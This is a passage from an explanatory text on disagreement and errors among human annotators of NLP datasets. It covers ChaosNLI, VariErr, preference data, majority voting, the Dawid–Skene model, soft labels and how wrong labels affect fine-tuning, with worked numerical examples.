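| Adrin's hands are cocking a pair of pistols | Adrin is preparing to fire | 3 neutral, 2 entailment | 94 entailment, 5 neutral, 1 contradiction |
| A person glides under a huge parachute | The person is falling to safety | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |
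| For men at a bar, a beautiful woman was the attraction | The men did not appreciate her figure | 3 contradiction, 2 neutral | 56 contradiction, 44 neutral |

The pistols item has a clear answer that the original majority missed. The parachute item is ambiguous, since the glider may be escaping danger or enjoying a hobby. Across the dataset, the new majority label differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. The items whose label changed make up about 4% and 5% of the full sets from which the researchers selected them.

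A separate group of workers then labelled 200 items from each set, with 100 labels per item. Their majority matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items. The shares of votes were also similar. On a distance measure that runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for completely different ones, the two groups were 0.06 to 0.07 apart, while the models that Nie and colleagues tested were at least 0.22 from the human shares. Random slips can't explain a split that a new crowd reproduces so closely, but a common misunderstanding could, for instance if half of all workers ignore the word "definitely" in the instructions.

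The models, all from 2020 or earlier, were right on about 90% of the items with the most human agreement but only about 50% to 60% of those with the least. Even a perfect reader could not score well on items that split workers evenly, because the majority label depends on which workers happened to take part.

It is hard to predict from an item's grammar whether annotators will disagree about it. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tagged ChaosNLI items for words such as "not", "most" and "only", which change what follows from a sentence. These features explained only a few percent of the variation in disagreement. Since ChaosNLI contains few items on which people agree, the features might explain more in an ordinary dataset.

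### Asking annotators for their reasons

Vote counts do not show why an annotator chose a label. For VariErr NLI, Weber-Genzel and colleagues took 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI and asked four annotators to write one sentence explaining each label they gave. Annotators could give an item more than one label. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label. This produced 7,732 judgments.

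Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the people who gave it still accept their own explanation for it. In one item, the premise is that missionaries made little effort to convert local people in Asia, and the hypothesis is that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction. One also chose entailment, with an unrelated explanation about a speaker who "does not understand". All four judges, including the annotator who wrote that explanation, rejected it, so entailment counts as an error for this item and contradiction does not.

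The annotators had given 878 different labels to the 500 items, counting a repeated label on the same item once. The second round removed 129 of them (15%):

| Labels kept | Number | Average per item | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All labels from the first round | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Labels whose own authors still accepted them | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Labels that most of the other annotators accepted | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

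The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle more than two annotators and several labels per item. About half the increase came from people withdrawing their own labels, so a good part of the original disagreement was error. But even after peer review, a fair number of items still had more than one label.

Whether a label counts as an error can depend on who judges it. In the item about newspaper preprints priced as low as 5 or 6 cents, one annotator argued that this contradicted a price of $5. The annotator later rejected that argument, because "as low as" sets no upper limit, but two peers accepted it. The label is therefore an error if annotators judge their own explanations, but valid if their peers do. Self-judgment also misses persistent mistakes, because annotators will probably approve them again. Of the 153 "neutral" explanations that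 failed either check, 92 failed only the peer check.

### A measurement model for labels

Chew and colleagues fit their three sources of error into a model from psychology and survey research, where a person's answer is a true value plus error. For labels, the true value belongs to the item:

observed label = true value + item difficulty + annotator tendency + situational slip

Each source of error leaves a different pattern, so each needs a different remedy:

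| Source of error | What to expect | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Item difficulty | Many annotators get the same items wrong, so extra labels can repeat the error | Clearer guidelines, more context |
| Annotator tendency | One person errs in the same way on many items | Training, or more annotators with different tendencies |
| Situational slip | Errors follow no pattern across items or people | Shorter sessions, repeated labels |

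Categories can't be added like numbers, so the model adds the terms on a scale of log-odds and converts the sum into a probability. Suppose an average annotator has log-odds of 2.2 of labelling an easy issue report correctly, which is a probability of 90%. A hard report lowers the log-odds by 1.4, and a careless annotator lowers them by 0.5:

- average annotator, easy report: 2.2, or 90%
- careless annotator, easy report: 1.7, or 85%
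- average annotator, hard report: 0.8, or 69%
- careless annotator, hard report: 0.3, or 57%

Carelessness lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points on the easy report and 12 on the hard one. A check that uses only easy control questions will therefore underestimate how much annotators differ.

For subjective tasks, Chew and colleagues add a term for each annotator's own stable view of an item. If an annotator always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive, then "offensive" is the true value for that annotator, and their label is an error only if it differs from that value.

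They applied both versions of the model to VariErr. In the version with one truth, the correct label was the one whose explanations had received the most approval. Errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 in log-odds) than between annotators (0.30). Sentence length and shared words predicted almost nothing, but the odds of an error were nine times as high on ambiguous items, with estimated error rates of about 35% compared with about 6% on other items. This link partly follows from the definitions, because an item counted as ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it, and any label other than the most approved one counted as an error.

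The evidence for situational slips is weak. The model needs repeated labels to detect them, but VariErr's annotators labelled each item once. Chew and colleagues treated two ways of scoring the same label as two labelling occasions. The small variation they found (0.22) therefore reflects the scoring rules and may have nothing to do with tiredness or distraction.

In the version with individual truths, a label counted as an error if the annotator who gave it later rejected the explanation for it. Under this definition, annotators differed greatly (1.19) and items hardly at all (0.05). The odds that people rejected their own labels were about a third lower on ambiguous items, as one would expect if they had good reasons for their choices.

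To find out whether a task has one shared truth, Chew and colleagues look at who accepts whose labels. They split the variation in the second-round judgments into four sources. With one shared truth, the differences between items should be much larger than everything else. Without one, the differences between labellers, and between particular pairs of labeller and judge, should be much larger than those between items. The variances for VariErr were:

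| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---:|
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Pair of labeller and judge | 0.23 |
| Labeller | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr is closer to a task with individual truths, citing the effects of judges and of labeller-judge pairs. The figures do not fit either pattern well. Items matter far more than labellers or pairs, which counts against the conclusion. Judges matter most, but a judge who rejects many explanations may simply have a stricter idea of what "makes sense". In four of the 16 pairs, people judge their own labels, so some of the variation between pairs may come from people favouring their own work. With only four annotators, none of these estimates is precise. Chew and colleagues describe such results as evidence of several valid readings, not proof, since two people may agree because they share a bad habit.

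*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that annotators have stable tendencies. It compares the labels of the four VariErr annotators, who all saw the same items. One chose "neutral" for nearly 60% of labels and another for 44%. In some cases two annotators gave the same reason, that the premise did not mention something, but one chose "neutral" and the other "contradiction". They disagreed only about what the categories mean, so a clearer definition could settle the dispute.

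### Disagreement about preferred answers

Companies train chatbots partly on preference data, in which people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) reports that annotators disagree on over 30% of the examples in two such datasets, and that "pure annotation error" explains fewer than 25% of these cases. It takes both figures from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which did not measure annotation error.

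Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual judgments behind MultiPref (10,000 pairs of answers, four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five annotators each). Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, or about 31% overall. These counts leave out pairs on which every annotator saw a tie or had only a slight preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other.

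The researchers then read samples of the disagreements and listed likely causes. Length was the most common, in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Others included vague requests, formatting and refusals to answer. The "errors" category, at 14% and 24%, refers to mistakes in the chatbots' answers, which annotators may overlook or weigh differently. The percentages add up to about 160% in each dataset because one disagreement can have several causes.

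None of the categories covers an annotator who misread the question or clicked the wrong button. The claim of "fewer than 25%" seems to come from subtracting from 100% Zhang and colleagues' figure of over 75% for disagreements that involve matters such as length, complexity or a vague request, but the remainder is not a count of annotators' mistakes. The study also can't rule out that such mistakes are common, because if one annotator chose at random between a long and a short answer, a researcher could easily attribute the disagreement to length. Measuring the share of plain errors would take a second round like VariErr's, in which annotators see their choices again.

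### One true label or several

Researchers who treat disagreement as noise can cite many disputes that better information resolved. The VariErr annotators withdrew 15% of their labels, and 94 of 100 workers agreed about the pistols. Xiao and colleagues blame guidelines for much of the trouble in stance and sentiment data. Their annotators reached a single label for every user after seeing more of each user's posts and discussing the cases on which they differed. A single standard also makes quality control possible, because a label can be wrong only by some standard. And many systems have to act on one answer, as when a project holds back a release for major bugs.

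Definitions can also produce agreement without resolving the doubt. If two annotators both leave doubtful reports as "bug", as Herbold and colleagues did, they will agree on every report that neither of them understands. A definition can't supply missing information, such as why the person with the parachute was gliding. Financial pressure can produce agreement too. Munir and colleagues, who reviewed 346 papers on data annotation, report that crowd workers suppress their own judgment because buyers reject work that departs from the instructions.

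Those who want to keep disagreement argue that a majority label discards facts about the readers. In the Chicago study, a vote dominated by students would have labelled many posts harmless that local people found aggressive. Xu and colleagues go further and call preserving such differences a *Selbstzweck*, or end in itself. Discarding them also causes practical problems. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare the answers in MultiPref, it picked a winner about as often in disputed pairs (74%) as in pairs on which people agreed (73%). Scores based on such verdicts penalise a chatbot for giving answers that many people prefer.

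But some disagreement comes from mistakes rather than differences of opinion. Keeping every label in VariErr, for example, would preserve the misreading of "5 or 6 cents" as five dollars. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) also warns of circular reasoning. A dataset builder may call a task subjective because annotators disagree, then treat the disagreement as legitimate because the task is subjective. Avoiding this requires separate evidence, such as written reasons, repeated labels or a second group of annotators.

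Which position is right depends on the question that annotators answer. Some questions have an answer that does not depend on the annotators, such as whether a report describes a bug under written rules or whether a tweet's author supports legal abortion. If annotators disagree on such a question, somebody made a mistake, the rules are unclear or information is missing. A single label is appropriate if the dataset's builders can find the answer, and "cannot tell" is better than a guess if they can't. GoEmotions raters also answered a question of this kind, because they had to identify the emotion the writer expressed. If three raters choose three emotions for one comment, the writer did not necessarily feel all three.

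When a question is about annotators' own reactions, such as which answer they prefer or whether a remark offends them, the spread of responses is the answer. A dataset should keep the individual labels or their shares (a soft label), and some information about the annotators. Questions on the same topic can differ in this respect. "Does this post offend you?" asks annotators for a reaction, while "Does this post break our rule against insults?" asks them to apply a rule, and a moderator may have to give a single answer even in a close case. Xu and colleagues suggest following the courts, which issue one binding decision but publish the dissenting opinions.

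Sentence inference has defined categories, and some answers are plainly wrong, but a short premise often allows more than one reasonable reading. VariErr accepts several labels per item and removes those whose stated reasons fail a check. This approach suits sentence inference better than forcing a majority label or keeping every vote.

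## Combining several people's labels

Each item needs labels from more than one person, whether the dataset's builder merges them into one label or keeps them as a soft label.

### Majority vote

The simplest way to merge labels is to take the category with the most votes. Suppose three annotators label each report, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, so that one person's mistake on a report doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right if at least two of them are:

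- all three right: 0.8³ = 0.512
- exactly two right: 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384
- total: 0.896, or 89.6%

If five annotators each label an item correctly 80% of the time and make errors independently, the probability that at least three of them are correct is 0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.3277 + 0.4096 + 0.2048, or 94.2%.

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, used this sum to show that each extra vote adds less than the one before. The gain also depends on how accurate the annotators are. The majority vote of three annotators who are each right 70% of the time is right 78.4% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than a single vote. If three annotators are right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, their majority is right 85.5% of the time, so using only the best annotator would give more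 accurate labels.

Majority vote also ignores how common each category is. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, studied the case of two categories and annotators who all have the same error rate for both categories. They showed that no other method can beat majority vote if each category's share lies between the error rate and one minus the error rate. For annotators who are right 80% of the time, that means between 20% and 80%. If only 5% of messages are spam, a message with two "spam" votes and one "not spam" vote from these annotators has a 17% chance of being spam.

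Unequal error rates cause similar problems. Suppose three people label each report in the invented dataset, and each mislabels 5% of bugs and 20% of non-bugs, as the people who filed the reports did. A report with two "bug" votes and one "not bug" vote then has a 52% chance of not being a bug, because these annotators rarely call a bug "not bug".

### Shared misreadings

The gain from voting depends on annotators making independent errors. If every non-bug in the invented dataset is equally likely to be mislabelled, extra votes remove most of the errors. But suppose, as before, that 100 of the 120 wrong "bug" labels fall on the 200 feature requests, because half of all annotators think a feature request is a kind of bug. A majority vote of three randomly chosen annotators will then mislabel half of the feature requests on average, the same as a single annotator would.

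| Votes per report | Wrong labels, errors spread evenly over non-bugs | Wrong labels, errors concentrated on feature requests |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 140 | 140 |
| 3 | 65 | 106 |
| 5 | 35 | 101 |

Each annotator has the same transition matrix in both columns, so a buyer can't tell from the matrix alone how much voting will help. If 60% of annotators held the mistaken belief, more votes would make the labels worse, with three votes mislabelling 65% of the feature requests and five mislabelling 68%.

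Real annotations fall short of the independent case. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, give accuracy figures for two crowdsourced text datasets that also have expert-confirmed labels. The last column below applies the sum for independent errors to their averages:

| Dataset | Labels per item | Average annotator | Majority vote | Majority vote if errors were independent |
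|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RTE (sentence inference) | 10 | 83.6% | 89.3% | about 99% |
| Film reviews (sentiment) | about 5.5 | 77.1% | 88.5% | about 92% |

The average gives each annotator equal weight, however many items they labelled, so part of the gap could come from less accurate annotators labelling more items. But even if the typical RTE label were right only 75% of the time, a majority vote of ten independent labels would be right about 95% of the time, so some sentence pairs probably mislead most people who read them.

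*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much shared errors reduce the value of extra votes. If the correlation between votes is γ, the average of n votes varies as much as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent votes. At a correlation of 0.1, five votes are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, and a thousand to about ten. Hiding earlier votes from later annotators removes one source of correlation. In simulations for *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* (2021), predictions about voting held when annotators differed widely in skill, but failed when annotators sometimes copied the previous vote. Hiding votes does not correct misunderstandings that annotators already have, which require better instructions.

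### The Dawid–Skene model

A buyer could give more weight to better annotators, but finding out who they are seems to require the correct answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for patient records, where several doctors may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. Their method estimates the annotators' error rates and the true categories together:

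1. Take the majority label as each item's provisional category.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the provisional categories to estimate that person's transition matrix, and count how common each category is.
3. For each item and category, multiply the category's share by the probability that each annotator would give the label they gave. Scale the results to add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with these probabilities in place of the provisional categories, until they stop changing.

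Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara label ten reports. Ana is careful, Ben is careless, and Cara calls too many things bugs.

| Reports | Ana | Ben | Cara | Majority | Probability of "bug" after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| 1, 2 | bug | bug | bug | bug | 100% |
| 3 | bug | not bug | bug | bug | 100% |
| 4 | not bug | bug | bug | bug | 43% |
| 5, 6, 7 | not bug | not bug | bug | not bug | 11% |
| 8 | not bug | not bug | not bug | not bug | 0% |
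| 9, 10 | not bug | bug | not bug | not bug | 0% |

The majority makes four reports bugs and six not. Counting each person's labels against these gives the estimated matrices:

| Annotator | Said "bug" for the 4 provisional bugs | Said "bug" for the 6 others |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ana | 3 | 0 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 |
| Cara | 4 | 3 |

For report 4, Ana said "not bug" and the other two said "bug":

- bug: 0.4 × 1/4 × 3/4 × 4/4 = 0.075
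- not bug: 0.6 × 6/6 × 2/6 × 3/6 = 0.100

The probability of "bug" is 0.075 / 0.175, or 43%, so the model's label is "not bug", against the majority vote. The probability falls to 27% after the second round and 22% after the third. Ben's vote counts for little because he makes errors in both directions. Cara's "bug" also counts for little, but her "not bug" is strong evidence because she never used it for a provisional bug. An annotator with a consistent bias can therefore be as useful as a more accurate one, and a single weight for each person can't capture this.

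Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, applied the model to crowdsourced labels of word meanings. For each of 45 words, such as "help" and "date", they collected up to 25 labels on each of about 1,000 sentences. For 42 of the words, the model assigned a label with a probability above 0.99 to at least 80% of the sentences. Each final label cost 33 cents, compared with 70 cents for a label from trained students. But the probabilities are the model's own estimates, and there was no expert standard to test them against.

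*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested both methods in simulations, where the correct labels are known. One simulation had twelve annotators who missed one category more often than the other, and two of the twelve were adversarial. With three votes per item, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% of the correct labels and majority vote recovered 79.4%. In another simulation, without the adversaries and with equal error rates for both categories, Dawid–Skene's advantage was only 3.0 to 3.5 points. The simulated annotators behave just as Dawid–Skene assumes, so these gains are probably close to the best case.

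### Where the model fails

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that each annotator's error rates stay constant and that, once the true category is fixed, annotators' errors are independent of one another and of the particular text. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, found some support for stable habits. Given a group of 50 labels and explanations, a classifier could identify which of the four VariErr annotators had written them 96% of the time, although the explanations reveal writing style as well as labelling habits. The assumption that the text makes no difference has less support, since Chew and colleagues found that errors in VariErr varied more between items than between annotators when each item had a single true label.

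The model fails when most annotators share a bias. If Ben and Cara both counted feature requests as bugs, the majority labels for those reports would be wrong from the start. The model would then count Ana's correct labels as errors and give her labels less weight. The same can happen when the labellers are language models that make the same mistakes.

The model also needs enough labels from each annotator. With two categories it estimates only two error rates per annotator, but with 28 categories, as in GoEmotions, it would need 756, and many crowd workers label too few items for that. Even the two-category example above has too few labels. If the rounds continue, the model eventually estimates Ana's error rates as zero, from only ten reports. Passonneau and Carpenter added a small fraction to each count, which prevents estimates of exactly zero but doesn't make up for having too few labels.

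Ambiguous items have no single true category, but the model will usually assign them one. Suppose 25 annotators, each assumed to be right 80% of the time, split 15 to 10 on a report, and the two categories are equally common. Each majority vote multiplies the odds by 4 and each minority vote divides them by 4, so the final odds are 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. The model therefore gives the majority category a probability above 0.999, even though 10 annotators disagreed. Many of the probabilities above 0.99 in a study with 25 labels per item may be too high for this reason. Wullschleger and colleagues also warn that such models can underrate annotators who hold valid minority views.

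Later versions also model the difficulty of each item. In *Whose Vote Should Count More*, Whitehill and colleagues (2009) proposed a model called GLAD, in which the probability of a correct label is 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. An annotator with an ability of 1 is right 88% of the time on an item with an ease of 2, and 55% of the time on one with an ease of 0.2. In GLAD, competent annotators come close to guessing on hard items but don't tend towards the same wrong answer, so the model doesn't solve the problem of shared misreadings.

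Wullschleger and colleagues tested models of this type, borrowed from the theory of school examinations, on six datasets of text, images and music. The models had the best F1 on four, but by small margins. They estimated annotators' abilities more reliably than the difficulty of items. The researchers also trained classifiers with these and other methods that use individual votes, and none was significantly better than training on majority labels in both F1 and calibration (how well a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right). The researchers did not tune the training settings for each method, and doing so could change the results.

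### Training on soft labels and scoring against them

If a report has two "bug" votes and one "not bug" vote, its soft label is 0.67 for "bug" and 0.33 for "not bug". Training compares this with the model's own probabilities through a penalty called cross-entropy:

penalty = −(0.67 × log q + 0.33 × log(1 − q))

Here q is the probability that the model gives to "bug". When the model is trained on the annotators' shares, the penalty is 0.84 at q = 0.9 and reaches its minimum of 0.64 at q = 0.67, the share who chose "bug", so training pushes q towards that share. With the majority label "bug", the penalty is −log q, which keeps falling as q approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty about a report on which the annotators disagreed.

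Software that accepts only one label per example can still use the votes. Sheng and colleagues suggested making a copy of the item for each label and weighting each copy by its label's share of the votes. Another option is to show the model a different annotator's vote in each pass through the data. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) found that, for images, this second method matched people's judgments better than soft labels when each item had only a few votes, and equally well when each had about 50.

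Accuracy can't show whether a model has learned the shares, because probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for "bug" count as the same answer. Researchers therefore also measure how far the model's probabilities are from the soft label, often using KL divergence, which equals the cross-entropy penalty minus its lowest possible value. In the example, q = 0.9 gives 0.84 − 0.64 = 0.20.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared both kinds of training on two text datasets, using fixed text representations from OpenAI with a small trainable classifier on top:

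| Dataset | Labels per item | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL divergence, majority labels | KL divergence, soft labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ChaosNLI (sentence inference) | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN (politeness) | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |

Singh and colleagues report that soft labels reduced KL divergence by 32% on average, but only their image dataset had a reduction of that size. The reductions on text were 13% and 16%. The accuracy gain on ChaosNLI may not carry over to ordinary data, because that dataset consists of items on which annotators had disagreed. Similarly, in an image study, *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), soft labels added 4.0 to 7.1 points of accuracy over majority labels on deliberately ambiguous images, and much less on clear ones.

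KL divergence is also biased towards models trained on soft labels in this comparison, since that training directly minimises it. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) makes the same point about a similar measure, after finding that soft labels brought a model closer to experts' judgments of manuscripts without making it more accurate.

### The Learning with Disagreements task

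Learning with Disagreements is a series of competitions for systems that predict how people will disagree. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. Teams could predict the soft label for each item, the label that each annotator would give, or both. The table shows the distance between predicted and actual soft labels, where lower is better. The fixed guess is the most frequent soft label in the training data. The scores can't be compared between rows, because two of the datasets use rating scales.

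| Dataset | Items | Best system | Fixed guess | Random guess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Irony in online replies, nine languages | 18,778 | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.687 |
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 1.543 |
| Paraphrases, rated −5 to 5 | 500 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 3.350 |
| Sentence inference (VariErr) | 500 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.676 |

The best systems learned something about disagreement. The leading systems on the two small datasets also used the annotators' written explanations, which most datasets lack. Individual annotators' labels were harder to predict in datasets with many annotators. On the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators, the best system got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for a fixed guess.

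The three teams ranked highest overall predicted individual annotators' labels and then combined them into a soft label. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025) predicted each annotator's labels by showing a language model earlier labels from the same person. The winning team found that such examples helped a great deal, while the annotators' age, gender and other personal details hardly helped. But every annotator in the test sets had appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the systems would predict a new annotator's labels.

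The competition doesn't show whether soft labels make better training data than majority labels, because the organisers' baselines were only guesses. Direct comparisons of the two suggest that soft labels bring a model's probabilities closer to the distribution of people's labels but have little effect on accuracy unless many items are ambiguous.

### Why community labels need new annotators

None of these methods works with one label per item, which is all that most community datasets have. An issue on GitHub usually has one recorded type, and a Reddit user chooses their own flair. Even in FineWeb-C, where anyone could rate the same page, each page has about 1.3 labels on average. A maintainer who corrects an issue's type has already seen the first label, so the correction isn't an independent second vote.

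When each item has only one label, the Dawid–Skene model treats that label as the majority, estimates that every annotator is perfect, and stops. The soft label likewise always gives 100% to the recorded category. Some paid datasets have the same limitation because their builders publish only the merged label. Xu and colleagues report that the major public datasets of preferences between chatbot answers have either one annotator per item or a single merged label.

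A builder who collects new labels can still use the old ones as evidence. Suppose a new annotator, who is right 90% of the time for both categories, labels the invented dataset without seeing the tracker's labels. When the two disagree, the better choice depends on which of them said "bug":

| Tracker label | New label | Probability that the report is a bug |
|---|---|---:|
| bug | not bug | 26% |
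| not bug | bug | 27% |

When the new label disagrees with the tracker's, the builder should accept a new "not bug" but reject a new "bug", because only 4% of the tracker's "not bug" labels are wrong. This rule depends on the tracker's error rates, which the builder can estimate by having experts check a sample. It also assumes that the new annotator doesn't share the reporters' misunderstandings.

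## What wrong labels do to a model during fine-tuning

Developers who can't pay for new annotators usually fine-tune a model on the labels they already have. How much the wrong labels harm the model depends on how many there are and whether they follow a pattern it can learn.

### How a recorded label moves the model

With one recorded label per item, the cross-entropy penalty is −log q, where q is the probability the model gives that label. Suppose the model gives a feature request a 10% probability of being a bug. The penalty is −log 0.9 = 0.11 if the recorded label is "not bug", and −log 0.1 = 2.30 if somebody wrongly filed the request as a bug.

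The training algorithm then adjusts the model's score for "bug" (the log-odds behind its probability) in proportion to the gap between the model's probability and the recorded label, which counts as 1 for "bug" and 0 for "not bug". The model's probability is 0.1, so the correct label lowers the score in proportion to a gap of 0.1, and the wrong label raises it in proportion to a gap of 0.9. The algorithm treats a wrong label the same way as a correct label on a hard example, so a wrong label changes the score most when the model is confident of the right answer.

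Similar texts with different labels pull the model's prediction in opposite directions, and these pulls partly cancel. Suppose 100 reports that don't describe bugs are so alike that the model gives each the same probability q of being a bug, and 20 of them are wrongly labelled "bug". Those 20 pull q up with a total strength of 20 × (1 − q), and the other 80 pull it down with a strength of 80 × q. The pulls balance at q = 0.2, the share of "bug" labels in the group. Since 0.2 is below 0.5, the model still answers "not bug" for all 100 reports, including the 20 with wrong labels, but the errors have lowered its confidence to 80%.

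### Regular patterns first, odd labels later

A model can also memorise the 20 wrong labels, meaning that it learns to reproduce each one individually. This usually happens later in training. Hundreds of crash reports labelled "bug" all change the model in the same way, so it soon learns to connect crashes with bugs. To reproduce a single wrong label, the model has to use something that distinguishes that report from similar ones, such as an unusual product name, and only that one report trains it to do so.

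The balance shifts towards the wrong labels once the model has learned the regular patterns. Suppose it gives a probability of 95% to the correct category of every report in the invented dataset. Each of the 860 correct labels now pulls with a strength of 0.05, or 43 in total, and each of the 140 wrong labels pulls with a strength of 0.95, or 133 in total. The wrong labels make up 14% of the data but supply 76% of the pull. If the model has enough capacity and continues to train, it will eventually reproduce them all. It will then agree with all 1,000 recorded labels, although only 860 are right, and it may also give wrong answers to new reports that resemble those whose wrong labels it memorised.

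*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) summarises earlier research on when models learn wrong labels. One team found that neural networks learn clean patterns before they memorise noisy labels. Another fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to find names in text, using training data with some wrong labels, and described three phases: fitting, settling and memorisation. Stopping training before memorisation can therefore protect a model, but it doesn't help against errors that follow a pattern, because the model learns those early too.

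### How one-sided errors shift the threshold

The text of a report often leaves its category uncertain. Suppose that, of all the reports that read like "Export takes forever since the update", a share p are bugs. The people who filed the invented dataset label 95% of bugs and 20% of non-bugs as "bug". The share of these reports with the label "bug" is therefore

0.95p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.75p

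*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the general form of this equation for any two error rates. A model that has learned the frequencies in the labels will call a report a bug when 0.2 + 0.75p is above 0.5, which means p is above 0.4. With correct labels, the threshold for p would be 0.5.

| Share of such reports that are bugs (p) | Share with the label "bug" | Model's answer | Better answer |
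|---:|---:|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.43 | not bug | not bug |
| 0.45 | 0.54 | bug | not bug |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | bug | bug |

The shift lowers accuracy only slightly, because it changes the answer only for reports with p close to 0.5. Of 100 reports with p = 0.45, 45 are bugs and 55 are not, so a model that answers "bug" instead of "not bug" gets 10 fewer right. The larger effect is that the model reports too many bugs. Anyone who knows the two error rates can undo the shift without retraining by accepting the answer "bug" only when the model's probability is at least 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.575.

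More one-sided errors cause a larger shift in the model's decision threshold. In the rough transition matrix for the Apache projects, 98% of bugs and 29% of non-bugs have the label "bug". If a report has probability p of being a bug, its probability of being labelled "bug" is therefore 0.29 + 0.69p. A model that learned those frequencies would call a report a bug once p passed 0.30, because the probability of a "bug" label would then pass 0.5. Random errors cause no shift when there are two categories. At an error rate of 14% in both directions, the probability of a "bug" label is 0.14 + 0.72p, which passes 0.5 exactly when p does.

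### Why random errors cancel and patterned errors don't

The threshold of 0.4 assumes that the wrong labels fall evenly on all non-bugs. In the other version of the invented dataset, half of the 200 feature requests have the label "bug", compared with 5% of the other 400 non-bugs. Pan and colleagues allow the error rates to differ from text to text, and doing the same here gives two thresholds:

- If a report is either a bug or a feature request, the share of "bug" labels is 0.5 + 0.45p. This is above 0.5 whenever p is above 0, so the model answers "bug" if there is any chance at all that the report is one.
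- If a report is either a bug or some other kind of non-bug, the share is 0.05 + 0.9p, and the threshold is the correct one, 0.5.

Here the shift occurs only on feature requests. The model has learned a rule about them that its training labels support but the definition of a bug does not.

More data helps only against random label errors. A model trained on many similar texts tends to learn their majority label, so scattered errors have little effect. But if most annotators make the same mistake, a larger dataset only makes the model more certain of the wrong rule.

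### Random and patterned errors in a decision model

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared the two kinds of error on questions a support desk might handle. They fine-tuned Laya, a "decision encoder" with about 395 million parameters. It reads a message and a question with named options, such as which department should take a ticket, and gives each option a probability without generating text.

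A language model wrote each message to fit an intended answer. It then reread the message without seeing that answer, and Khan and Misri dropped the message if the model chose a different answer. This left 2,818 training rows (messages with their questions and answers) and 1,065 test items. Laya answered 69.4% of the test items correctly before fine-tuning and 86.9% afterwards.

Khan and Misri then replaced some of the training labels and left the test labels alone. For random errors, they chose among the other options with equal probability. For patterned errors, they always used the same wrong option, the one that models trained on clean labels ranked as most plausible. For example, they relabelled questions about logging in as questions about passwords. They also trained a much simpler classifier, based on counts of words and character sequences, on the same labels. The confidence column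 below is the accuracy plus the reported gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Wrong labels in the training data | Laya's accuracy | Change in points | Laya's mean confidence | Simple classifier's accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None added | 86.9% | | 93.5% | 85.9% |
| 10% random | 86.7% | −0.2 | 82.1% | 82.8% |
| 20% random | 83.5% | −3.4 | 71.2% | 79.1% |
| 40% random | 78.1% | −8.7 | 53.8% | 66.4% |
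| 20% patterned | 79.4% | −7.4 | 72.2% | 75.8% |

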